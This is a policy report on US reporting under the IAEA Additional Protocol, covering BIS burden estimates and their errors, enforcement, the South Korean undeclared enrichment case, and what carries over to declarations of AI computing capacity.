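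Research accounts for 186 of the 269.5 hours at Commerce locations. When the government asked for comments in 2002, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, replied that it expected no significant burden on industry and that research would be affected most.

### Errors in the site figures

Building descriptions take 444 hours in these tables, almost half the national total. BIS calculated this by allowing six hours for each of 74 forms. But the two organisations that estimated the time for a building form gave 180 and 132 minutes, an average of 2.6 hours.

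BIS seems to have copied the averages for location forms into the site table, although the two series don't correspond. The third location form covers research, while the third site form covers buildings, so BIS gave each building the six hours meant for a research project. It likewise gave manufacturing at sites the 74 minutes meant for a mine instead of 143. In the row for contact details, BIS entered nearly 55 hours, but eleven forms at 48.6 minutes each take about 9 hours.

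Correcting all three rows reduces the total for sites from 530 hours to about 237, and the national total from 920 hours to about 627. At BIS's hourly rate, the corrected national total costs less than $29,000 a year.

Even the corrected figure for buildings may be too high. An operator submits a separate Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Form AP-C* for each building, and the form has a box to tick if the building has not changed. Ticking that box for a warehouse described the year before should not take two and a half hours. BIS acknowledges in the supporting statement that the work at sites fell sharply after the first year because little changes, but its calculation uses the full two and a half hours for every building form.

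### Which year, and how many respondents

BIS labels the tables as 2022 data, but the form totals and every row, including the single form on privately funded research, match the figures it gave earlier for 2019. BIS most likely reused the old table, since an exact match after three years is hard to believe even if nuclear research and manufacturing change slowly.

The number of respondents is also uncertain. The supporting statement counts 63 locations and 11 sites, 74 places in total, but uses 100 respondents to calculate storage costs. One organisation can have several locations, so there should be fewer organisations than places. Dividing the published cost by 74 instead of 100 raises the average from $427 to $577.

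Neither average describes a typical reporter well. A location spends about six hours a year on its forms, which BIS would value at $283. A site spends 48 hours according to the published figures, or about 22 after the corrections.

The notices that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes to invite comments give much higher numbers. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (BIS, August 2023) put the number of respondents at 500. In December, BIS raised it to 549 in a notice with the same title, without explanation. Both numbers exceed the 308 forms in the tables, so they can hardly be counts of organisations.

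The figure of 500 probably dates from an estimate based on activities in 2010. For that estimate, BIS expected 488 forms, ten replies to compliance questions and two IAEA visits, a total of 500 responses. Someone may have copied the number of responses into the line for respondents. The August notice also repeats that estimate's storage cost of $5,400, which is eight times the current cost.

The tables may also omit some forms. In 2010, NRC licensees filed 169 forms on exports of listed equipment and material. The later tables show none, although the NRC still requires exporters to report every quarter. It seems unlikely that American companies exported nothing on the list for a whole year. At BIS's figure of half an hour per form, another 169 forms would add about 85 hours.

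### What the government spends

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the government's cost at $1,087,203 a year, about 25 times the published cost to companies and universities.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| One full-time NRC employee | $137,318 |
| Two half-time Commerce employees | $149,885 |
| System maintenance and support | $800,000 |

Almost three-quarters of the government's spending goes to the computer system. Companies could not yet use the system when BIS made the estimate, though BIS may already have been using it internally to compile the declaration. Without the system, the government would still spend about $287,000, nearly seven times what the companies spend.

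Much of this cost probably depends little on the number of forms. A secure database for 300 forms a year may cost almost as much to maintain as one for 3,000, and however many forms there are, somebody has to know the rules and be available when the IAEA asks for a visit. The total comes to about $3,500 for each of the 308 forms. A larger reporting system might cost much less per form, although its staff would have more forms to check.

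The estimate covers only the Commerce Department and the NRC. It leaves out the time that other agencies spend reviewing the draft declaration for national security, and the Energy Department's work collecting information from its own laboratories.

### What the hours leave out

BIS says its hours include reading the instructions, searching existing records and gathering the data. But BIS counts hours only from completed forms, so it misses any search that ends without one. A university that spends a week questioning its professors and finds nothing to report adds zero hours to the national total, as does a metalworking company that pays a lawyer and learns that its products aren't on the list.

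In its *Proposed Agency Information Collection* (2008), the Department of Energy estimated how long contractors would need to identify reportable activities as well as describe them. The estimate was 40 hours a year for a contractor with one or two activities and up to 400 hours for one with 30 to 40.

Forty hours is more than five times what BIS would estimate for the university's single project. The search does not explain the whole difference, because the Energy Department also included training on its software and expected most respondents to be contractors running large installations. It also made the estimate before anyone had filed a report. But Idaho National Laboratory's experience of sorting basic from applied research suggests that identifying the reportable projects can easily take longer than writing a paragraph about each.

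The Energy Department expected 10 to 15 respondents, whose hours are not in BIS's total. If each had only one or two activities to report, together they would spend 400 to 600 hours a year. A few large laboratories could raise that figure well above BIS's total of 920 hours for the rest of the country.

If each of the 74 places in BIS's tables also needed 40 hours, the total would rise to 2,960 hours and the cost to about $135,000, still only an eighth of what the government spends. Company lawyers and engineers may cost more than the federal employee whose pay BIS uses, but even at three times the hourly rate, the cost would be well under half of what the government spends.

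The current estimate also leaves out visits. Before reporting began, BIS expected an IAEA visit to take 576 hours of a company's time. After inspectors made two visits in 2010, it cut the estimate to 48 hours, assuming that three employees would spend one day preparing and another with the inspectors. The lower figure is based partly on experience, but both visits were to places that the NRC regulates. A university whose staff had never met an inspector might need longer to prepare. Even 48 hours is nearly seven times what BIS estimates the university would spend on its report.

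BIS also does not estimate the monetary value of the business secrets that a report might reveal, which would be difficult without evidence that a disclosure had harmed someone.

Protocol forms are a small part of the safeguards paperwork at nuclear plants. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* (2025), a short online summary of an NRC notice, reports the NRC's estimate of 3,234 hours a year for ten licensees, or about 323 hours each. This estimate covers safeguards reporting and record-keeping more broadly and may overlap with BIS's figures, so the two can't simply be added together. It suggests why a plant operator might barely notice the extra forms, whereas a university would have to set up its reporting from scratch.

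### Earlier estimates

BIS has revised its estimate several times since 2008.

| Basis of estimate | Reporting places | Hours for forms | Hours for visits and compliance questions | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2008 | 129 | 2,161 | 1,196 | 3,357 |
| Activities in 2010 | 85 | 731 | 113 | 844 |
| Activities in 2019, as published | 74 | 920 | Not included | 920 |
| Activities in 2019, with the site figures corrected | 74 | 627 | Not included | 627 |

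The 2008 forecast was much too high, at least by the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own method. Fewer places reported than BIS had expected, and hosting a visit took far less time than it had forecast. BIS's *Proposed Information Collection; Comment Request; Additional Protocol Report Forms* (2014) and *Proposed Information Collection; Comment Request; Additional Protocol to the U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2017) still used the estimate for 2010, a total of 844 hours.

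The total later rose from 844 to 920 hours because the number of building forms rose from 23 to 74, each with the mistaken allowance of six hours. It rose even though BIS had dropped visits and compliance questions from it. With the building and manufacturing averages corrected for both years, the hours for forms fall slightly, from about 655 to 627.

Commerce locations filed fewer forms in each of their main categories in 2019 than in 2010. Forms on research with government involvement fell from 42 to 30, those on private research from four to one, those on manufacturing from 16 to 11, and those on mining from 19 to 16. The counts alone do not show whether activity declined or some organisations stopped reporting it.

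### How far the US figures apply elsewhere

The US total would be a poor guide to reporting time in a country where the IAEA safeguards every civil nuclear plant. American operators filed only 74 building forms, because only the sites of facilities selected by the IAEA need them, whereas Japan's first declaration covered 4,885 buildings. Describing those buildings would have taken about 12,700 hours at the 156 minutes per building that American respondents estimated, twenty times the corrected US total for all forms. Japanese operators may have worked faster, especially where many buildings were alike, but their total time would probably still have depended mainly on the number of buildings. The same is likely to be true in Euratom states without nuclear weapons, which also have to describe all their sites.

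Visits cost Japanese officials little time. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's staff spent an average of 1.6 person-days on each one in 2025.

The US figures should also apply in other countries to laboratories and factories outside nuclear sites, because the protocol requires much the same short description everywhere and writing it should take a similar amount of time. The cost of finding out whether a description is needed could vary more, because it depends on how clearly each government explains its rules and whether anyone is available to answer questions.

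## How missing or wrong reports are found and corrected

A report may be missing because a university does not know it has to file one, or because somebody is hiding the work. A report can also arrive on time and be wrong. Governments need a different remedy for each problem. The threat of prison won't prompt professors to file if they have never heard of the Additional Protocol. A seminar can tell them about the requirement, but it won't make a laboratory report work it is hiding.

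| Failure | Example | Domestic remedy | What might alert the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing about the duty | A privately funded team spins an empty centrifuge rotor | Outreach, advice, letters to likely laboratories | A published paper |
| Reporting wrongly | A tube maker gives the wrong production figure | Compliance requests, record keeping, amended reports | Trade records, earlier declarations, a visit |
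| Hiding an activity | An institute enriches uranium and tells nobody | Tips, investigations, penalties | Environmental samples, a visit, a published paper |

An accidental omission can become a deliberate one. A scientist who knew nothing of the rules in 2020 may learn of them in 2024, realise that several reports are missing, and decide to keep quiet. A sensible system therefore keeps the consequences of admitting a missed report small.

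### Finding bodies that have never reported

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named colleges and universities in an early leaflet on research reporting, and it still offers handbooks and telephone advice. It also periodically writes to organizations to ask for information about research, manufacturing or mining and check whether they comply, under the *Compliance review* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. A recipient can get one extension of up to 30 days and must explain anything it cannot provide. If it doesn't answer, BIS may investigate its reporting and record keeping.

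BIS could use these letters to find companies and universities that have never reported, as well as to check those that have. A letter to an engineering faculty would at least prompt someone there to read the definition of reportable research. But BIS's estimate based on 2010 allowed for only ten replies a year, far too few for a search of American universities, so BIS would have to choose recipients carefully. One way to choose them would be to search scientific articles, as Japan's safeguards office already does every month for the IAEA.

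According to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*, the Bureau of Industry and Security had also assigned an export enforcement agent to each of 29 research universities to help them protect sensitive work. The report does not connect this programme with the protocol, but an agent who already visits a university could easily ask about fuel-cycle research. Anyone who learns of a past or likely violation may also notify the bureau's export enforcement office, under section 785.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2008). A former employee or a competitor may be the most likely source of a tip about a private laboratory that publishes nothing.

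### Correcting a wrong report

A company has to amend its report if it finds a mistake itself or if an IAEA visit reveals one. After such a visit, BIS writes to the company and says what to change. BIS may accept a letter in place of the forms.

Correcting a report accurately depends on the records behind it, which can be lost when a business is sold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a graphite plant is sold in June and the buyer agrees to report for the whole year, the buyer must obtain the seller's records for January to June. Without them, nobody could check the production reported for those months.

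BIS has little to compare most reports with. If a tube maker reports making 260 tonnes, BIS has no other form to check that figure against. It can look for a sudden change from the previous year or a contradiction between two forms, but a mistake that the company repeats every year will look consistent.

Trade is easier to check because both the exporter and the importer can report a shipment. In fiscal year 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the IAEA quarterly reports covering 261 exports of nuclear-related equipment and materials. The IAEA can ask the importing countries to confirm these exports. This check cannot detect a shipment that neither side reports.

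### Penalties for refusing or hiding

Section 8141 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to wilfully fail or refuse to submit a required report, keep required records or let the government see them. Because the failure must be wilful, a professor who did not know about the form has not committed this offence, and neither has a company that made an innocent error. Someone who learns of the duty and then ignores it has probably committed it.

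The statute sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* section raises this to $39,106. Each day of wilfully blocking an authorized IAEA visit counts as a separate violation, but this daily rule does not apply to a missing report. Either kind of violation can also lead to a criminal fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

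The maximum civil penalty is large enough to deter an ordinary reporter, since it is more than a hundred times BIS's estimate of what the hypothetical university would spend on its first report. It may be too small to deter a company that is hiding something valuable, and the risk of prison probably matters more there. The maximum for violating the main export control statute is nearly ten times as high, at $374,474.

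The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement* (2008) part sets out how BIS would pursue a civil case.

1. BIS investigates and sends a letter of intent to charge, which gives the company time to discuss a settlement.
2. If the company does not respond, BIS may issue a formal notice stating the alleged violation and the maximum penalty.
3. The company has 15 business days to ask for a hearing. (Another section of the same part gives 15 calendar days, so a cautious lawyer would use the shorter period.)
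4. An administrative law judge hears the case and recommends a decision.
5. The Commerce Department has 60 days to change the decision before it becomes final, and the company can then appeal to a federal court.

The judge must consider how blameworthy the company was, whether it can pay, whether it has broken the rules before, and whether it has an internal compliance programme. Voluntary disclosure is not on the list, but the judge may also weigh "such other matters as justice may require". A company with missing reports would probably want firmer reassurance that coming forward would reduce its penalty before it contacted BIS.

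The government can also ask a federal court to order a company to do what the Act requires. In many cases this would be the most useful power, because the IAEA needs the information and a fine does not supply it. The provision for such orders does not mention wilfulness, so the government may be able to get the report without first proving that the company meant to break the law.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often BIS uses these powers, because hearings are closed unless the judge decides otherwise, and a company can settle before one takes place. BIS does pursue companies under the other laws it enforces. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 53 administrative enforcement actions with about $108 million in civil penalties, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. But export control law determines what that report covers, so it provides little evidence either way about protocol cases.

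In Europe, Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lets the Commission punish companies that break their safeguards duties. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. These penalties are a serious threat to a fuel plant but matter little to a rotor workshop that has no nuclear material and reports under national law. Each country therefore has to set its own penalty for workshops that don't return the form.

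### How the IAEA looks for gaps

The IAEA compares the state's declaration with other information, including the material accounts, earlier declarations, scientific papers, trade records, commercial satellite images and the results of visits. If something does not fit, it asks the state, which has to pass the question on to the company or university. For some locations, inspectors come to resolve a question only after the IAEA has asked for clarification, according to a leaflet from the Bureau of Industry and Security. A good written answer may therefore make a visit unnecessary.

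Different sources of information help find different kinds of missing or wrong reports. Satellite images can show a new building that is missing from a site map, or trucks at a mine that the state calls closed, but not what a chemist is doing at a laboratory bench. Published papers can reveal university research, but they appear late, and a private laboratory may publish none. Environmental samples are the most powerful evidence of secret work with uranium or plutonium, because tiny traces survive cleaning and last for decades. However, sampling can't detect work on a centrifuge rotor that has only been spun without uranium in it.

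Private research that uses no nuclear material and leads to no publication is the hardest for the IAEA to find. The IAEA depends heavily on how well the government has looked for it, or on a tip.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The best-documented case of late disclosure involves the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state institute that inspectors already knew well. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes how KAERI enriched uranium and tried to separate plutonium without anyone reporting this to the agency. South Korea's safeguards agreement had been in force since November 1975. Its Additional Protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, and most of the disclosures came over the next nine months.

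| Activity | When | Material | Result | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide | A very small amount at 0.72% uranium-235, barely above the natural level | The IAEA asked after reading open sources; South Korea declared it on 21 October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | April–May 1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, irradiated in a reactor | A solution with less than 40 mg of plutonium, by South Korea's estimate | Environmental samples; South Korea acknowledged it on 31 March 2004 |
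| Conversion to uranium metal | 1980s | Natural uranium | About 154 kg of metal | IAEA verification from August 2004 revealed part of it |
| Laser enrichment | January–May 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg, enriched to 10.2% on average and up to 77% | South Korea disclosed it with its first protocol declaration on 23 August 2004 |

The plutonium case took longest. In 1981, KAERI put a small five-pin fuel assembly into a research reactor in Seoul and irradiated it for 82 days. South Korea reported the irradiation to the IAEA. The following spring, scientists dissolved the assembly in a hot cell and tried to extract plutonium from part of the solution. On its inventory list of 31 May 1982, South Korea still recorded the assembly as being in the reactor. In September 1983, it wrote the assembly off as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

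These false entries stood for two decades. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from the hot cells. Such sampling was still fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation that December. South Korea admitted the experiment in a letter in March 2004, more than six years after the first finding.

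In the more recent laser experiments, the scientists used atomic vapour laser isotope separation, which heats uranium metal to a vapour and uses finely tuned lasers to pick out atoms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser centre in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003, but South Korea refused both times. In March 2004, once the protocol was in force, it let inspectors in but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It continued to say that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

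On 23 August, South Korea told the IAEA that this was wrong. Its account at first covered three experiments in January and February 2000. After further inspections, the IAEA believed by November that there had been at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, including tests of uranium evaporation. It dated the enrichment runs to January, February and May 2000. Some of the earlier work used depleted uranium that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. South Korea's first declaration also left out part of the work on uranium metal.

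### What the government said it knew

The South Korean government said that scientists had done all this without its knowledge or authorization, and that it had discovered the laser enrichment only in June 2004. The IAEA (2004), in its first public statement on the case, attributed to the government the claim that it had not known, and did not endorse it. The government later said that the president of KAERI had authorized the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists.

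The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI did not tell the science ministry about the enrichment until late June 2004, apparently because it thought the amount of uranium was small enough to conceal. On this account, South Korea was in breach because the institute had hidden its work from the ministry.

The ministry may well not have known, but that is a weak excuse. KAERI was a state institute, and the IAEA's two requests to visit the right laboratory should have prompted officials to question the scientists closely. Either they did not ask, or they accepted a false answer and passed it on to the IAEA as the country's own assurance. A government that forwards a laboratory's denial without checking it shares responsibility if the denial is false.

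After August 2004, South Korea cooperated with the IAEA. It supplied the missing accounting reports and let inspectors interview scientists and take samples. Inspectors put seals on the main parts of the dismantled laser equipment and on the plutonium solution. But officials said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained. The laboratories that had made uranium metal had been gone since 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced. One batch of material, supposedly from uranium ore in a former coal mine, turned out to be depleted uranium, which does not occur in natural ore. The IAEA was still looking into this in November.

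On 26 November, according to the IAEA (2004), its Board of Governors called South Korea's failure to report a matter of serious concern. The Board noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's corrections and concluded that the case "demonstrate[d] the utility of the Additional Protocol".

That conclusion is fair, but the protocol deserves only part of the credit. South Korea already had to report these experiments under its old safeguards agreement because they used nuclear material, and the IAEA had found the plutonium traces before the protocol took effect. The protocol got inspectors into the laser centre after two refusals and gave the government a deadline for describing its research. KAERI told the ministry about the enrichment about two months before the government submitted the declaration. The IAEA's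 report does not establish whether KAERI did so because it was answering questions for the declaration or because it realised that inspectors would soon be taking samples in rooms where it had vaporised uranium.

The case is also a poor test of how well the system finds private companies. KAERI worked at a known site, used nuclear material and left traces that a laboratory could detect fifteen years later. The IAEA would have none of these advantages in finding a start-up that designs centrifuges on a computer.

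A much milder case followed Japan's first declaration, when the IAEA found publications that the Japanese government had not known about. Ogawa does not say that any of them described work Japan should have declared.

### Why nobody knows the compliance rate

A compliance rate is the number of bodies that report divided by the number that should. BIS knows how many report, but nobody has published how many should. A government that has to search for these bodies probably doesn't have a complete list of them.

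The official figures do not show how many companies and laboratories fail to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recorded 298 changes and new activities in the declarations it submitted in fiscal year 2023, which shows only that companies and laboratories update their entries. The same BIS annual report gives a kind of compliance rate for exporters of military items, with 86% of 79 reviews finding no violation, but its section on the protocol contains nothing similar. A rate based on reviews of known reporters would show only how accurately they report, because it would leave out organizations unknown to BIS.

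The IAEA's broader conclusion applies to a whole country, so it can't show whether each company or laboratory reported correctly. A country can receive the conclusion even though a small laboratory forgot a form, or stay under evaluation for reasons unrelated to its companies' paperwork.

In the American system, privately funded research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste produces the fewest reports. BIS counted four such forms for 2010 and one for 2019. These low counts could have explanations other than widespread failure to report. The category excludes any project that uses uranium or takes federal money, and serious work on enrichment usually needs uranium at some point. Enrichment technology is also often classified, and companies leave classified information out of their reports.

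A count of one form in a year could mean that there was one project, or that there were ten and nine were never reported. Such a low count would be easy to prove incomplete, because anyone who found two eligible projects in that year would know that at least one was missing. In a category with several hundred forms, a few omissions would tell us much less.

BIS could get a better estimate by comparing its files with an independent list, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose it searched papers and patents, found 20 reportable projects, and had reports on 12 of them. That would suggest a reporting rate of 60% among projects that appear in papers or patents. If BIS had reports on 30 projects altogether, it could estimate the total as 30 × 20 ÷ 12, or 50, with about 20 missing.

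The method would probably underestimate the number of missing projects, because it assumes that a project that publishes is no more likely to report than one that doesn't. A large university tends to have both a publication record and an office that knows about government forms, while a small private laboratory may have neither. The lists would then overlap more than they would if publishing and reporting were unrelated.

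An outsider could draw up the list of papers but could not compare it with the companies' reports, which are confidential. BIS could make the comparison and publish the resulting percentage without naming anyone. Until BIS or another country's government does something like this, the available evidence doesn't show whether most bodies comply or many do not.

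## What carries over to AI compute declarations

BIS has tried to collect reports from AI companies as well as nuclear ones. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to it every quarter (Federal Register, 2024), but the rule never took effect. As of December 2026, some AI developers must register with a government, notify it of large models or report incidents, but the main American and European rules still don't give any authority a full list of who holds AI chips.

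Developers train an AI model by running calculations, called operations, on data, usually on thousands of specialised chips at once. Models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. Regulators therefore use the number of operations, or the number of chips that could perform them, as a rough sign of which models deserve attention. People in the field call this computing capacity "compute".

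### The 2024 proposal

Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that is linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. The same chip performs about twice as many at 8-bit precision, so roughly 50,000 would be enough. The draft did not specify a precision, so the owner of a cluster of 60,000 H100s could have read the rule as covering it or as exempting it.

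Reporting would have worked as follows.

1. A company that had done either of these things, or planned to within six months, would email BIS by the next quarterly date (15 January, April, July or October).
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover its training plans, its cybersecurity, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make the model do something dangerous.
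3. If anything was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. Once it had nothing more to report, the company would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The last step resembles the nuclear No Changes Report, but an AI developer would have kept writing to BIS for nearly two years after it stopped, while a university that ends a reprocessing project sends only one final update.

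BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, compared with about six for a typical nuclear location outside a site. The difference is probably because a nuclear report needs an address and a short description, while the BIS report would have required companies to describe their security and testing. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take companies to report only how many chips they have and where the chips are.

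BIS would also have needed to clarify whether the draft rule covered existing clusters. Its introduction said that companies that had already developed large clusters would have to report them, but the rule itself covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession". An owner whose cluster was already running could have argued that none of those words applied. The nuclear regulations avoid this problem by requiring an Initial Report on activities already under way.

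In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. Such thresholds do exclude small dangerous models and include large harmless ones. BIS had partly allowed for this by planning a separate survey of models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold a thousand times lower. But a numerical threshold lets a company work out in advance whether it has to report, which is easier than deciding, as a chemistry professor must, whether a project is "basic" research.

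The proposal carried out an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and none appears to have followed. BIS's power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act. It had already used that law in January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. The revocation did not change the law, but it removed the instruction to use it for AI. Nuclear reporting has a firmer basis, because a president cannot revoke the Additional Protocol Implementation Act by order.

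### What companies must report in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the duty closest to a compute declaration. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission can also request the model's technical documentation, which must state how much computation the training used and how long it took. These duties apply to models, so a cloud company that owns 200,000 chips but trains no models does not have to notify the Commission.

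New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). "Large frontier developers" must register and send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* defines them as developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

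The registration statement contains little about computing. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held companies, ownership. But section 1428 of the state's business law, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lets the responsible office decide what the statement must contain, so the office could presumably add a question about chips without a new law. Developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever certain facts change.

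New York also charges developers part of the cost of running the system, whereas the US government pays for its nuclear database. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against a company that fails to register.

In October 2026, the White House announced that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the announcement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

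BIS has meanwhile returned to the subject through export controls, releasing a rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese and other restricted companies that rent American chips in third countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the capacity of about 750 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Exporters and data centres must identify their customers and those customers' ultimate owners.

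CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also reported that the same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* lists them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and says that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption gives companies a benefit in return for reporting, and the nuclear system cannot offer a similar benefit to a university without nuclear material.

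| Rule | What triggers it | What the authority learns about computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations | That a model passed the threshold; the amount of computation on request |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | That the developer meets both conditions |
| White House incident reporting | A security incident involving a company's models | Probably nothing |
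| BIS export rule | Covered exports, including chips for data centres that serve restricted companies | Chips and customers named in licence applications |

Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Proposals for declarations between states

Unlike the Additional Protocol, none of these rules requires a government to pass what it learns to an international body. Researchers have proposed several ways to add that step.

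*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes that organisations confidentially declare what large clusters (thousands of high-end chips) they own and what they use them for. The declarations would go to a "verifier", which could be a government body or a third party. A declaration of use would include model weights, data and training code, which the verifier would examine with technology designed to stop the verifier from copying them.

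The paper adapts a framework used by the IAEA. A verifier would have to check four things:

- The declared work is what the chips really did.
- That work complies with the rules.
- Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.
- Nobody has a hidden cluster.

The US nuclear forms give the government a starting point for the first two checks but little help in finding a place nobody has reported.

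*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter scheme. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and includes a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that it declares to a new international technical body. By the same deadline, it would have to submit a register of the chips with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days after that. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

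The draft makes states responsible for the register and expects them to require owners to report the information. Governments use the same two-step arrangement for nuclear declarations. The draft's rules on training are far stricter than anything in the protocol. A state would have to report a training run of more than 10^22 operations before it began, hand over the code and provide access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

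*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that custodians of AI hardware tell their own government and an international agency modelled on the IAEA how much computation the hardware performs. Later, the hardware would send the figures directly to the custodian and the international agency. Europe's nuclear operators already report to a supranational body, the European Commission.

These proposals and rules differ enormously in the size of cluster they would cover.

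| Source | Threshold in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | More than 16 |
| BIS export rule of 2026 (access for restricted companies) | More than about 750 |
| Baker and colleagues' framework | Thousands |
| BIS proposal of 2024 | More than about 100,000 |

### How far nuclear practice fits

| | US nuclear reporting | Compute declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Roughly 100 organisations, some of which don't consider themselves nuclear | At most 15 companies under the 2024 proposal, many more with a low threshold |
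| Quantity | Tonnes or units for materials and products, a description for research | Chips held, operations performed |
| Independent records | Some for trade and mines, few for private research | Sales, imports, electricity use |
| Main secrets | Designs, production figures | Model weights, training methods |
| Military work | The government can exclude it | Undecided |
| Usual timetable | Yearly | Quarterly or before training in the main proposals |

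The strongest argument for copying nuclear practice is that the owners of very large clusters are few and easy to find. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure whether agencies could locate 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government that wants reports only from the largest owners could write to each of them, as BIS did in January 2024, rather than rely on professors it doesn't know about to read the regulations.

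The advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a medium-sized company could afford. With a threshold that low, a government would face the same problem it has with privately funded nuclear research, including owners who have never heard of the rule. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most their treaty would allow. A government that only wanted to know about the largest models could set the threshold much higher.

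It would still need information about smaller holdings. Suppose a company keeps 12 H100s in each of 20 buildings. No building exceeds Scher and colleagues' threshold, but the company owns 240 chips. The Additional Protocol addresses a similar problem with uranium. A state has to declare a single location only if it holds more than ten tonnes, but the state must also add up stocks of more than one tonne. A compute agreement could have owners report small clusters to their government, which would declare only the large ones and the total. The draft treaty forbids owners to split clusters to avoid the rules, but it requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that might create new clusters. Mexico objected to similar wording in the nuclear negotiations because it was imprecise.

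Chips are also easier to trace than research. A few companies make most of them, the chips have serial numbers, and sellers know who bought them. If sellers' records showed that American buyers had received a million chips and owners reported 940,000, officials would know that 60,000 were unaccounted for. Some would be broken, resold or in clusters too small to report, and others might be hidden. No seller keeps a comparable list of private enrichment projects, which is one reason nobody knows the nuclear compliance rate.

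Inspectors could also check declarations against electricity use. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If an owner declared 20,000 chips at a data centre that drew 100 megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to ask what else was there. There might be an innocent explanation, such as ordinary servers. Malaysia's plan to collect both import and power figures would allow this comparison.

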